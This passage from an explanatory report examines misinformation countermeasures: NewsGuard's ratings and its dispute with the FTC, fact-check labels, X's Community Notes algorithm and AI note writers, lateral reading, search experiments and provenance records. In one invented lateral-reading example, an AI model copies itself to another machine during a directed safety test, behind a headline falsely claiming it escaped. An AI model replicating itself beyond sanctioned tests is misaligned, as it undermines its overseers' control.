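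Even a perfect rating of a publisher would not show whether a particular story is true. Lin and colleagues point out that unreliable sites often reprint accurate news agency reports, and that respected newspapers can be biased. Rating every story would solve this but take far more work, so most schemes rate publishers.

### The charge of political bias

Because advertisers use the ratings, a low score can cost a publisher money. NewsGuard gives 20 points to the website of Newsmax, a television network friendly to President Trump. WTOP News quotes a Newsmax spokesman who calls Brill a Democratic activist and says Brill started NewsGuard to deny advertising to conservative media.

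NewsGuard (2026) replied in a petition to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that conservative outlets often score higher than comparable liberal ones. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* repeats some scores from a *Wall Street Journal* editorial: 92.5 for the conservative *National Review*, 80 for CNN, 69.5 for Fox News and 49.5 for the liberal channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC.

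NewsGuard's weights show which of its two most important criteria each site failed. Not publishing significant falsehoods is worth 22 points and responsible reporting is worth 18, while all the other weights are multiples of 2.5. A site can therefore score 69.5 or 49.5 only by keeping the 22 points and losing the 18. Fox News and MS NOW both did this, and MS NOW fell below 60 because it lost more points on the other criteria. Newsmax must have failed both of the most important criteria.

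A few comparisons chosen by one side are weak evidence that the ratings are fair. Comparing the average scores of all conservative and all liberal outlets wouldn't settle the question either, because one side's outlets may publish more falsehoods. NewsGuard could run a better test by having conservative and liberal analysts score the same sites separately.

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Pennycook and Rand tested NewsGuard's own ratings for political bias, so the independent evidence is indirect. NewsGuard is not alone in rating Newsmax poorly, since four of the other sets of ratings that Lin and colleagues compared gave it between 0 and 50 out of 100. But Lin and colleagues warn that a bias shared by all the experts would remain in their combined ratings. Pennycook and Rand's crowd ratings are a better check on shared bias, because they gave Republicans and Democrats equal weight and still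 agreed with fact-checkers about the worst sites. They are much less informative about outlets near the middle of the scale, where a small bias could move a score from 65 to 55.

In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC, accusing it of punishing the company for its opinions (NewsGuard, 2026). In May 2025 the FTC had demanded records going back to NewsGuard's founding, and the company handed over more than 40,000 pages, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). That September the FTC (2025) approved a merger between two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on the condition that the new company would not withhold advertising from publishers because of their politics unless a client asked it to. NewsGuard called this condition a blacklist in its lawsuit. The FTC denies that its demand for records was retaliation.

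The FTC withdrew the demand on 17 April 2026, but NewsGuard told MediaPost that it would keep fighting the merger condition (*FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*). NewsGuard also appealed against a lower court's refusal to grant an injunction (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). At the hearing on 6 October, the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what harm the company had suffered (Perlman, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, 2026). The appeal concerns what the government may do to a rating company, so its outcome will not establish whether the ratings are biased, though it could affect whether advertisers keep paying for them.

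### Claims about AI

Many claims about AI first appear in company announcements, preprints (research papers not yet peer reviewed) and personal newsletters. NewsGuard designs its criteria for news sites and gives no score to "platforms", which mainly host material that users publish with little vetting. Sites that host preprints or newsletters seem to fit that description. Lin and colleagues likewise left the blogging sites Medium and WordPress out of their comparison. None of the experiments described here tested ratings on preprints, newsletters or AI company announcements.

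Wider coverage of news sites would not fill this gap. NewsGuard says it rates more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of engagement. But a preprint that 300 specialists read adds almost nothing to that percentage, even if every later news story about a new danger depends on it. Microsoft tells schools that a site without a rating is not necessarily bad and usually has a small audience. Readers who take a missing rating as a warning would dismiss some of the best-informed writing about AI.

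Newspapers with high scores also repeat AI companies' claims. A newspaper can accurately report that a company says its new model is safe, and keep its full score even if the model turns out to be dangerous. The score is good evidence that the company made the claim but poor evidence that the claim is true. Rating the company's own website by NewsGuard's criteria might not help much. The site could earn points for naming its owner, although the owner's stake in the product is the main reason to doubt the site's claims.

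The closest test concerns climate science. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang et al., 2020) compared how journalism students, freelance workers, three journalists and three climate scientists rated the credibility of 50 articles. The average of about 15 ratings from the students or freelancers correlated at 0.9 with the journalists' ratings, but only 0.7 with the scientists'. When explaining their ratings, the journalists stressed the publication's reputation, while the scientists stressed the article's accuracy and evidence.

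With only three experts of each kind, these figures are rough. But if the same difference holds for AI, ratings by journalists or the public would mostly reflect how respectable a source is. Someone judging a company's claim about its latest model would learn more from knowing whether outsiders could repeat the test and how accurate the company's earlier claims were. A rating scheme could record both, but it would need raters who understand the research.

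## Fact-check labels and notes written by users

Social media platforms have tried two tools that check individual claims, which a newspaper's rating doesn't do. In one, professional fact-checkers examine a post and the platform puts a warning label on it. In the other, users write a note correcting a post, and other users decide whether everyone should see the note.

### What warning labels do

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Participants were randomly assigned to see warning labels on a high proportion of the false posts or not. On average, the labels cut belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, according to *Fact-checking works* (2024), a summary by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es.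 Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

Among readers who distrust fact-checkers, the labels therefore had about half the average effect on belief and about two thirds of the average effect on what they would share. A reader can think fact-checkers are biased and still think that a post they label false is more likely to be false than one they haven't labelled.

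The experiments measured what people said they would share. For behaviour on a real platform, Maldita.es cites Meta's own reports that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a labelled post did not share it after seeing the warning. Meta's figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of them would have stopped at any pop-up.

### Why unlabelled claims gain credibility

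False claims are much easier to produce than to check, so most of them never get a label. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how labels affect belief in the claims that fact-checkers miss. They showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no labels, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. The table gives average belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

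| Headlines | Group without labels | Group with labels |
|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | 0.220 | 0.187 |
| False, unlabelled | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, unlabelled | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The labels lowered belief in the headlines that carried them and slightly raised belief in unlabelled headlines, both true and false. Belief fell more for labelled headlines that suited the reader's politics (by 0.043) than for other labelled headlines (by 0.023). This is evidence against the fear that people hold their beliefs more firmly when a fact-checker contradicts their own side.

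Overall, the labels reduced average belief in false headlines from 0.220 to 0.208 and raised discernment from 0.310 to 0.334. But if the effects on labelled and unlabelled headlines stayed the same size, labelling fewer than about a fifth of false headlines would raise average belief in false headlines overall.

The effects probably would not stay the same size, because a missing label is weaker evidence that a headline is true when fact-checkers check fewer headlines. If a reader thinks a headline is as likely to be true as false, and knows that fact-checkers catch half of all false headlines and never make mistakes, a missing label should raise her belief that it is true from 50% to 67%. If they catch only one in twenty, her belief should rise to only 51%. Even a few labels lower average belief in false claims for a reader who knows what share of false headlines fact-checkers catch. The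 harm arises when readers overestimate that share. Of the participants Pennycook and colleagues asked, 21.5% thought someone had checked and verified the unlabelled headlines.

In a second experiment, 1,568 people who use social media and sometimes share political content said which headlines they would consider sharing. This time the researchers stamped the word "FALSE" in red across three quarters of the false headlines. When no headlines were stamped, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When stamps were used, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. This spillover was larger than in the first experiment, but these participants also knew that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked, so they had good reason to take a missing stamp as some evidence that a headline was true.

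Adding a "TRUE" stamp to most of the true headlines removed the problem, and people became slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than when no headlines had stamps. However, fact-checkers would have to spend much of their time confirming accurate stories.

### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes, the system on the social network X, doesn't depend on a small staff of fact-checkers. It began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and it works in four steps:

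1. A volunteer contributor writes a short note, with a source, on a post that seems misleading.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0.
3. An algorithm estimates how helpful the note is, after allowing for the viewpoints of the people who rated it.
4. If the estimate is high enough, X shows the note under the post to everyone. Otherwise only contributors can see it.

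The pilot at first used a simpler rule, which required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". A well-organised group could meet that standard by itself. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe its replacement, which is a form of bridging: it favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. The algorithm predicts each rating as:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

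The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints only from the table of who rated which note and how, by finding the numbers that best reproduce that table. Raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints, and in practice negative numbers go with left-wing rating habits and positive numbers with right-wing ones. The last term of the formula captures the approval that a note gets because it suits its raters' viewpoints. Only the approval left over counts as helpfulness, and X compares that number with its threshold. X's guide to the algorithm has long given 0.40 as the basic threshold.

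Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and left-wing and right-wing raters have viewpoints of −1 and +1.

| Note | "Helpful" from the left | "Helpful" from the right | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| C | 20 of 20 | no ratings | −0.42 | 0.08 |

Notes A and B both have 95% approval, so both would have passed the old rule. A viewpoint of −0.5 explains every rating of note B, because the formula then predicts 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 from raters on the left and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 from raters on the right. None of note B's approval is therefore attributed to helpfulness, and X doesn't show the note. Raters on both sides approved of note A equally, so viewpoint explains none of its approval and it clears the threshold.

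Note C is harder to judge because only left-wing users have rated it. Their ratings fit an excellent note and a left-wing one equally well. The algorithm favours the left-wing explanation because it penalises a large helpfulness number more heavily than a large viewpoint number. If the penalty is five times as heavy, note C gets a helpfulness of 0.08 and stays hidden until some right-wing users rate it.

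### Effects on belief, trust and spread

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, also ran a survey experiment in which they randomly chose who saw notes. People who saw notes picked by the algorithm were less likely to agree with the posts' misleading claims, by about as much as other researchers have found for fact-checks by journalists. Asking people how accurate a post was missed much of this effect. A post can be accurate word for word and still give readers a false idea, and a note can correct that idea without changing how accurate they think the post is.

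An experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that people trust notes more than generic misinformation flags, which give no explanation. According to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, this is because a note addresses the particular post and supplies context.

Studies seem to disagree about whether notes reduce the spread of posts. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that had none, and estimated that a note reduced reposts by 46% once it appeared. Chuai and colleagues (2024) estimated that notes reduced spread by 62% and doubled the odds that users would delete their own posts. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), also by Chuai and colleagues, found no significant effect on retweets or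 likes when the system expanded. Engagement with misleading posts fell after the expansion, but engagement with accurate posts fell in parallel.

Both results can be right, because the first two studies looked at posts after they had received a note, while the third looked at total engagement. Most notes never appear, and those that do often appear after the post has already spread. Suppose X shows notes on a tenth of misleading posts, and three quarters of a post's reposts happen before its note appears. A 46% cut in the remaining quarter lowers that post's total by 11.5%. Across all misleading posts, if they spread equally, the reduction is about 1%, which a study of the whole platform could easily miss.

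These proportions are invented to illustrate real bottlenecks. Miller and colleagues report that a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict in June 2026 had fewer. Even among human-written notes with enough ratings to judge, only about one in ten appeared. Raters can also change their minds, and Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes how someone can organise them to vote a note down.

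### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025 X has allowed anyone to run an AI system that proposes notes. X gives these AI writers lists of posts on which users have requested a note, or under which they have asked X's chatbot whether the post is true. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, at least 95% of which need working links. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

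hit rate = (notes shown − notes judged unhelpful) / all its notes

An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can write 500. The notes are labelled as AI-generated. Human contributors rate them, and the usual algorithm selects which ones to show.

The AI system that writes the most notes is Community Writer, owned by SpaceXAI, the company behind X. Its models draft several candidate notes for a post, and other models discard the ones that raters would probably dislike. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings.

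Coverage has improved. In September 2026, X showed 86% more notes a day than just before AI writers arrived. Miller and colleagues, who work for SpaceXAI, say the AI notes add to human notes rather than replace them, and point out that no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a displayed note. But a person who sees a decent AI note under a post has no reason to write another. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of displayed notes in September, then everyone else, including other AI writers, produced about 11% fewer displayed notes than a year earlier. So AI has probably added many notes and replaced some human ones.

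The evidence on speed is more limited, because it compares writers with each other and doesn't measure how much sooner readers now see notes. Where the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note, the Community Writer was first on 60% of posts. It still has to wait for users to flag a post. The median post was about three hours old when it entered the broadest of X's lists, and ten hours old when it entered the narrowest. The note then has to collect ratings, and AI can't speed that up much.

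People still decide which notes appear, though AI increasingly selects the notes they vote on. The Community Writer's models use past ratings to predict which notes people will find helpful. It also withdraws a note after as few as three ratings if the note looks likely to fail. This saves volunteers' time, but an accurate but unwelcome note may be withdrawn before many people have considered it.

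In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They work at MIT, but both have published with X's Community Notes staff. Their system wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI was at a disadvantage because it had to wait for users to flag a post. Its notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes, and X's algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

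The AI's notes did better on individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, and left-leaning raters favoured them by nearly as much. The difference was only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, although Li and Bakker describe the advantage as holding across the political spectrum. When the same person rated both kinds of note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI's note was rated higher in 54% of the rest. The AI's notes are therefore at least as acceptable as human ones, with a small advantage.

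Raters praised the AI notes for better sources and more neutral language. But they complained that the note wasn't needed in 37% of their less favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI often corrected jokes, satire and plain opinions as if they were factual claims.

### Other platforms and the wider web

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced something similar. According to Meta's page *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, notes are live in the United States on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Meta is testing them in 16 Latin American countries. Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and plans to end it in other countries where notes work well. A note on Meta's platforms does not reduce how widely a post spreads. Advertisements can't receive notes, so users can't add them to an AI company's paid claims about its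 product.

User-written notes may get worse if platforms use them to replace professional fact-checkers. Research reviewed by Miller and colleagues found that notes on falsehoods that had already been documented were twice as likely as other notes to cite fact-checking sources, and that volunteers tend to build on professional work when a false claim is common. If platforms stop paying for that work, contributors will have less to cite.

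Forethought proposes extending notes to the whole web. Its sketch shows an imaginary article that blames data centres for a water crisis, with a card beside it explaining that farming had contaminated the water. Because most web pages would never attract enough raters, AI would predict which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful and show those straight away. The system would then use readers' actual reactions to correct its predictions.

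X's experience suggests that these predictions are not yet good enough. The Community Writer has a large archive of ratings to learn from and several layers of filters, yet only 8 to 10% of the notes it submitted from X's main lists in June 2026 were eventually shown. Some of the others were good notes that too few people rated. But a browser tool that published everything its filters approved would still show many notes that had not received broad agreement and might never receive it.

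The tool would also have to reach people who read misleading pages, which most participants in the NewsGuard experiment seldom did. If notes became common across the web, readers would have more reason to take a missing note as a sign of approval. That would be a mistake on a contested subject, where a note can be missing only because its raters disagreed.

### Notes on claims about AI

Bridging selects for agreement, which is only a rough guide to truth but works well on some subjects. Miller and colleagues report that Allen and colleagues (2024) judged 97% of a sample of notes on Covid-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Notes on vaccines can cite a large body of research that most raters will accept, but much of the argument about AI risk concerns events that haven't happened. If someone says that AI experts expect extinction, a note can correct them by citing the 2022 tournament, in which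 the experts' median estimate was 3%, but it can't establish whether that estimate is right.

The algorithm also measures only one kind of disagreement. It gives each rater a single viewpoint number, which mostly reflects whether they are on the political left or right. Suppose that fear of AI is as common on the left as on the right, and so is dismissal of the danger. A post warns of human extinction, and somebody adds a note calling the warning baseless. If 95% of the people who rate the note are dismissive, it gets 95% approval from both left and right. Its ratings look exactly like those of note A in the table, so X shows it as though opponents had agreed. The same would happen to an alarmist note if most of the raters were worried. If the two camps rated notes in equal numbers, no note that divided them would appear, however accurate it was.

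How often this happens is unknown. The closest data come from Li and Bakker, who sorted posts by topic. Their AI writer had its clearest advantages over human writers on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. But those posts are mostly about whether a machine made a picture or video, and the AI writer lacked specialised tools for detecting this. We can infer little from this result about notes on what AI can do or how dangerous it is.

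X publishes its notes and ratings, so a researcher could check how well raters' viewpoint numbers predict their votes on notes attached to posts about AI risk, compared with notes on immigration or taxes. If the numbers predicted votes on the AI notes poorly even though raters were sharply divided, bridging would offer little protection against one-sided notes about AI risk.

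## Checking claims and images for oneself

Most misleading posts never get a fact-checker's label or a displayed note, so readers often have to check claims for themselves. Some schools teach lateral reading, which means judging a page by leaving it to see what other sources say about it. Other aids take less effort, such as a prompt to think about accuracy before sharing. For images and videos, viewers may also have a record of how the file was made, a label saying that AI produced it, or a result from detection software.

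### How lateral reading works

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people evaluate live websites: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. The historians and students often trusted easily faked features, such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers left an unfamiliar page and opened new tabs to find out who was behind it.

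Suppose a citizen sees the headline "Study proves Orion-4 AI escaped its developer's servers 14 times". It links to a polished report by the Centre for Machine Containment, whose web address ends in .org. (The model, the centre and the rest of this example are invented.) He could proceed as follows:

1. He puts off reading the report, because a well-written report from an unreliable publisher could mislead him.
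2. He opens a new tab and searches for the centre's name rather than the headline.
3. He looks through the whole list of results before clicking, and skips the centre's own pages.
4. He learns from an encyclopaedia and a newspaper that a company selling AI security software founded the centre last year and pays for it.
5. He searches for the claim in neutral words, such as "Orion-4 safety test copying itself", and finds the original test report. The testers had told the model to copy itself to another machine inside a closed network, and it succeeded in 14 of 200 attempts.

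The headline is false because nothing escaped, but the test result is real and may be important. If the citizen had stopped at step 4, he would have known that the centre had a motive to exaggerate but not whether it had done so. Lateral reading, narrowly defined, covers only the first four steps, though some courses also teach students to trace a claim to its origin.

### What students learn

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested the method in government classes in an urban school district in the American Midwest. Teachers gave 271 students six lessons of up to an hour each over three months, while 228 other students took the usual course.

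In one lesson, students compare what they learn from a page's appearance with what they learn by checking other sources. They start with the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a .com address, simple text and prominent requests for money. Other sources describe the foundation as a respected and highly cost-effective charity. The students then look at a post by a doctor with over 280,000 followers and discover that US regulators had warned him three times about illegal health claims.

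Wineburg and colleagues' tests included a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies and a photo of flowers that an unknown user linked to the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The photo task tested whether students recognised that they had too little information to judge the photo.

Students who took the lessons doubled their scores but still earned only half the available points, according to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*. The tests before and after the lessons used different material, so an easier second test could explain part of the gain. Comparing the students with classes that served as a comparison group is a better check, and the researchers found a significant benefit from the lessons.

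Other courses have changed students' search habits even more. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied 87 college students who took an online course. Only three read laterally before the course, and 67 did afterwards. In Canada, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) studied 2,278 school students who took a course called CTRL-F. The provider's own account, *The Evidence*, reports that students read laterally 11% of the time before the course and 59% afterwards, and that the skills lasted six weeks. Only 994 of the students took the delayed test, and they may have had the keenest teachers.

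Changing how people search does not guarantee better judgements. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of four ways to teach people to judge sources. Lateral reading had the largest average effect, 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. But results varied so widely that roughly one in ten similar results would favour the comparison group. Across all four methods, search behaviour improved by 0.51 standard deviations and judgements of credibility by only 0.29.

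Even these averages may be too high. Fendt and colleagues think missing studies are unlikely to distort their results much, but one of their own checks suggests otherwise. About 51% of the results they collected were statistically significant, whereas their model implies that only about 16% (margin of error 6% to 32%) of all the results researchers obtained would have been. We would expect such a gap if researchers had left many disappointing results unpublished.

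### When searching raises belief in false news

Many guides tell people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments between 2019 and 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They showed Americans popular articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers judge the same articles.

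In the first experiment, encouraging people to search raised the proportion who rated a false article as true from about 30% to 36%. The table shows the percentage-point change in the proportion who rated articles as true in each experiment. The last column shows the change in discernment, which is the change for true articles minus the change for false ones.

| Experiment | Who was compared | False articles | True articles | Discernment |
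|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different people | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3, months after publication | Same people, before and after searching | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4, Covid-19 articles | Same people, before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5, searching required | Different people | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had believed it switched to "false".

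The effect on discernment is less clear. In the second, third and fourth experiments, everyone searched before giving their second answer, so the researchers could not separate the effect of searching from that of a second look. The first and fifth experiments randomly assigned people to search or not, and in both, belief in true articles rose by more than belief in false ones. Searching therefore seems to have made people more trusting of articles in general, whereas some warnings make people more sceptical in general. However, the differences in the last column are rough, and some of the smaller ones could be due to chance.

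More trust can be useful. In the first experiment, searching raised belief in true articles from little-known, low-quality outlets by 10.5 points, compared with 4.5 points for true articles from mainstream ones. Most people already believed the mainstream articles, so belief in them had less room to rise. A reader who searched for every article she saw would gain from this, because most news is true, but she would gain much less if she searched only for stories that looked suspicious, since more of those would be false.

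The fact-checkers often disagreed about the articles. Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis of the first four experiments using only the false articles that would still have been rated false if one fact-checker had changed their mind. Belief in these articles still rose after searching, but the rise was no longer statistically significant in two of the four experiments.

### What people find when they search

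In the fifth experiment, software recorded the first ten Google results that people saw. Aslett and colleagues used NewsGuard's scores to identify unreliable news sites. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one.

The increase in belief in false articles was concentrated among people whose search results included unreliable sites. This doesn't prove that those results caused the false belief, because people chose their own search terms, and those already inclined to believe a story may have searched for it differently. People who saw mainly reliable results were neither more nor less likely to believe false articles than people who didn't search. There may have been little for them to find, since fact-checkers can take days or weeks to publish a verdict.

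Search terms made a large difference. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable outlets rarely use such a phrase, so a search for it mostly finds people repeating the story, a problem researchers call a data void.

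About 9% of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Removing the original article from the results lowered the figures to 57% and 18%, so the headline searches were also finding other unreliable pages. But few people searched this way, and these searches made up only about a quarter of all those that returned an unreliable site, so teaching people not to paste headlines would leave most of the problem unsolved.

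People checking claims about AI can make the same mistake. If the citizen had searched for "Orion-4 escaped", he would probably have found a dozen sites repeating the centre's headline and mistaken them for independent confirmation.

### Why these results don't refute lateral reading

Aslett and colleagues tested the simple advice to search. Lateral reading adds instructions about what to search for and which results to ignore. A lateral reader first asks who published the story, and can't learn that from several copies of it on unknown sites. Aslett and colleagues note that fuller courses teach more than the advice they tested, and say lateral reading deserves further testing.

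So the two sets of findings are compatible, but the classroom results do not show that trained people would avoid the problem. Most of the school tests asked students to judge sources, often well-established ones with plenty written about them, while the search experiments asked people to judge claims that were usually only a day or two old. Researchers could test this directly by training some people in lateral reading, giving everyone new articles on the day of publication, and recording what they searched for and believed.

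The closest test is *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults. Some participants learned to check news outlets by lateral reading, and others learned to search for specific claims. Discernment improved slightly in both groups, though not all of the gains were statistically significant. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources, while searching for claims raised trust in trustworthy ones. The trial found no sign that either method backfired.

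Two weeks later, the trained groups were no longer measurably better than the comparison group, partly because discernment had improved in all the groups. Participants may have learned something from the first survey, or the later questions may have been easier. Either way, the trial gives little reason to expect one short lesson to have a lasting effect on adults.

Searching can also reduce false belief. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos at 2.2 after watching them and 1.9 after searching online. The topic alone can't explain why this result differs from those of Aslett and colleagues, whose fourth experiment also concerned Covid-19. The low initial ratings suggest that many viewers had doubts before they searched, which could have led them to look for corrections.

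### Prompts, tips and games

Lateral reading takes a few minutes per claim, and people scrolling through a feed will rarely spend that long. Platforms could instead interrupt them briefly. Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, asked 1,668 people which headlines they would share. Some first had to say whether each headline was accurate, and others also had to explain why.

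Asking people about a headline's accuracy made them less willing to share false headlines and, to a lesser degree, true ones, whether or not they also had to write a reason. Requiring a written reason reduced the proportion of false headlines among those shared more than the accuracy question alone did. Adding a checklist of possible reasons did not reduce it further.

Whether such a prompt counts as a success again depends on whether researchers measure the difference between the rates at which people share true and false posts, or the ratio. In an example from Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, a user shares 20% of the true posts she sees and 10% of the false ones, and a prompt lowers these rates to 15% and 5%. The difference stays at 10 percentage points, but if she sees equal numbers of true and false posts, the proportion of her shared posts that are false falls from a third to a quarter. The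 researchers prefer the ratio because the improvement builds up as other people reshare her posts.

With their numbers, three rounds of sharing would leave one false post for every eight true ones without the prompt, and one for every 27 with it. However, fewer than half as many true posts would survive all three rounds with the prompt. That could be a serious loss if the true posts include an accurate warning about a dangerous AI system.

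Tips also differ in their effects. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* compared several kinds in an experiment with 1,336 people. Advice to consult outside sources, for instance by lateral reading or searching for earlier copies of an image, raised belief in true news and lowered belief in false news. Advice to look for clues within the content, such as unusual formatting, made people more sceptical of both. Looking for clues is a particular problem with AI-made images, because developers keep removing the visible errors people are told to look for.

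Some tips help for longer than the German lessons did. Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2023) found in *Debunking “Fake News” on Social Media* that a media-literacy intervention still helped people two weeks later.

Another approach uses short games, in which players typically act as a producer of misinformation and practise tricks such as stirring up anger or impersonating an expert, so that they recognise these tricks later. The main criticism is that the games may only make players more sceptical in general. Even discernment scores can fail to show this, because a player who becomes more cautious can score higher without gaining any skill.

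Suppose a reader believes a headline if it seems true enough to her. Her ratings of how true headlines seem form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for true headlines and one for false, and the average for true headlines is 1.28 standard deviations higher. If her threshold for belief is at the false average, she believes 90% of true headlines and 50% of false ones. After playing a game, she raises the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages and believes 74% of true headlines and 26% of false ones. Her discernment, the gap between the two percentages, has risen from 40 to 48 points, although true and false headlines seem just as different to her as before.

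Researchers can separate skill from caution by asking people how confident they are in each answer and using those ratings to estimate how well they tell true headlines from false ones. A defender of the games could reply that caution is worth teaching if people are too trusting. In the example, this is right if half of all headlines are false, because the player's share of correct answers rises from 70% to 74%, but if only 5% are false, it falls from 88% to 74%.

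### What a provenance record contains

An image can mislead in ways that a written claim can't, because people tend to treat it as direct evidence. A provenance record is signed data attached to an image or video that states how someone made and edited it. The best-known version is called Content Credentials, and it works roughly like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI image generator writes a record, which may include the date, the device and whether AI produced the image.
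2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and includes it in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key, which lets anyone check who issued the record and whether someone has changed it since.
4. When somebody edits the image in a program that supports the system, the program adds a new signed entry that refers to the earlier one.

A viewer's software computes the hash again and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the viewer may see a small icon that she can click to read the history. On a website or app that doesn't support the system, she sees no icon.

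The record attached to an image is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the old record, and many platforms strip attached data when they compress an uploaded image. Some companies also hide a watermark in the image or keep a database of known images, so that software can recover the lost record. Heavy editing can make these methods fail too.

A valid record does not show that the image supports the claim made about it. Someone could post a genuine picture of smoke rising from a factory and say it shows a fire at an AI company's data centre. A date or place in the record might expose the lie, but only to a viewer who opened the record. In the Fukushima task, a record could have confirmed that the photo of the flowers came from a camera, but not what had deformed them.

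Anyone can also photograph a fake image on a screen, and the camera will sign the result as a real photograph, which it is, though not of the event it seems to show.

### AI labels and missing labels

Platforms can use provenance records, watermarks or an uploader's own statement to label content as AI-made. Fact-checkers' warnings, by contrast, tell readers that a claim is false. Walke and Nürnberger (2026), in *Belief in False Information*, list 13 studies in which people were more likely to believe false information that had no label. An AI label shows only how the content was made, and an article can be accurate with an AI-made illustration or misleading with a real photograph.

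A test of AI labels needs posts with true and false claims, some of each with AI-made images and some with camera-made ones. Without all four combinations, the tester could mistake general scepticism for better judgement.

As with fact-checkers' warnings, people may trust unlabelled content too much. Suppose 30% of the images in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels 40% of these and no others. Out of 100 images, 12 have labels. Of the remaining 88, 18 are AI-made, so a viewer who took a missing label as proof that an image was real would be wrong about 20% of the time.

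The people most determined to deceive are the most likely to remove a record or use a generator that doesn't write one. If the platform labels only 5% of their images, a missing label is almost no evidence about whether an image is one of theirs. Labels will work best on content from people who aren't trying to hide that they used AI.

Viewers can also mistake a real video for a fake. An employee who leaks a genuine video from inside an AI company may strip its record to protect her identity. If viewers expect every real video to have a record, the company could cite the missing one to suggest that the video is fake.

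### What viewers do with a detector's verdict

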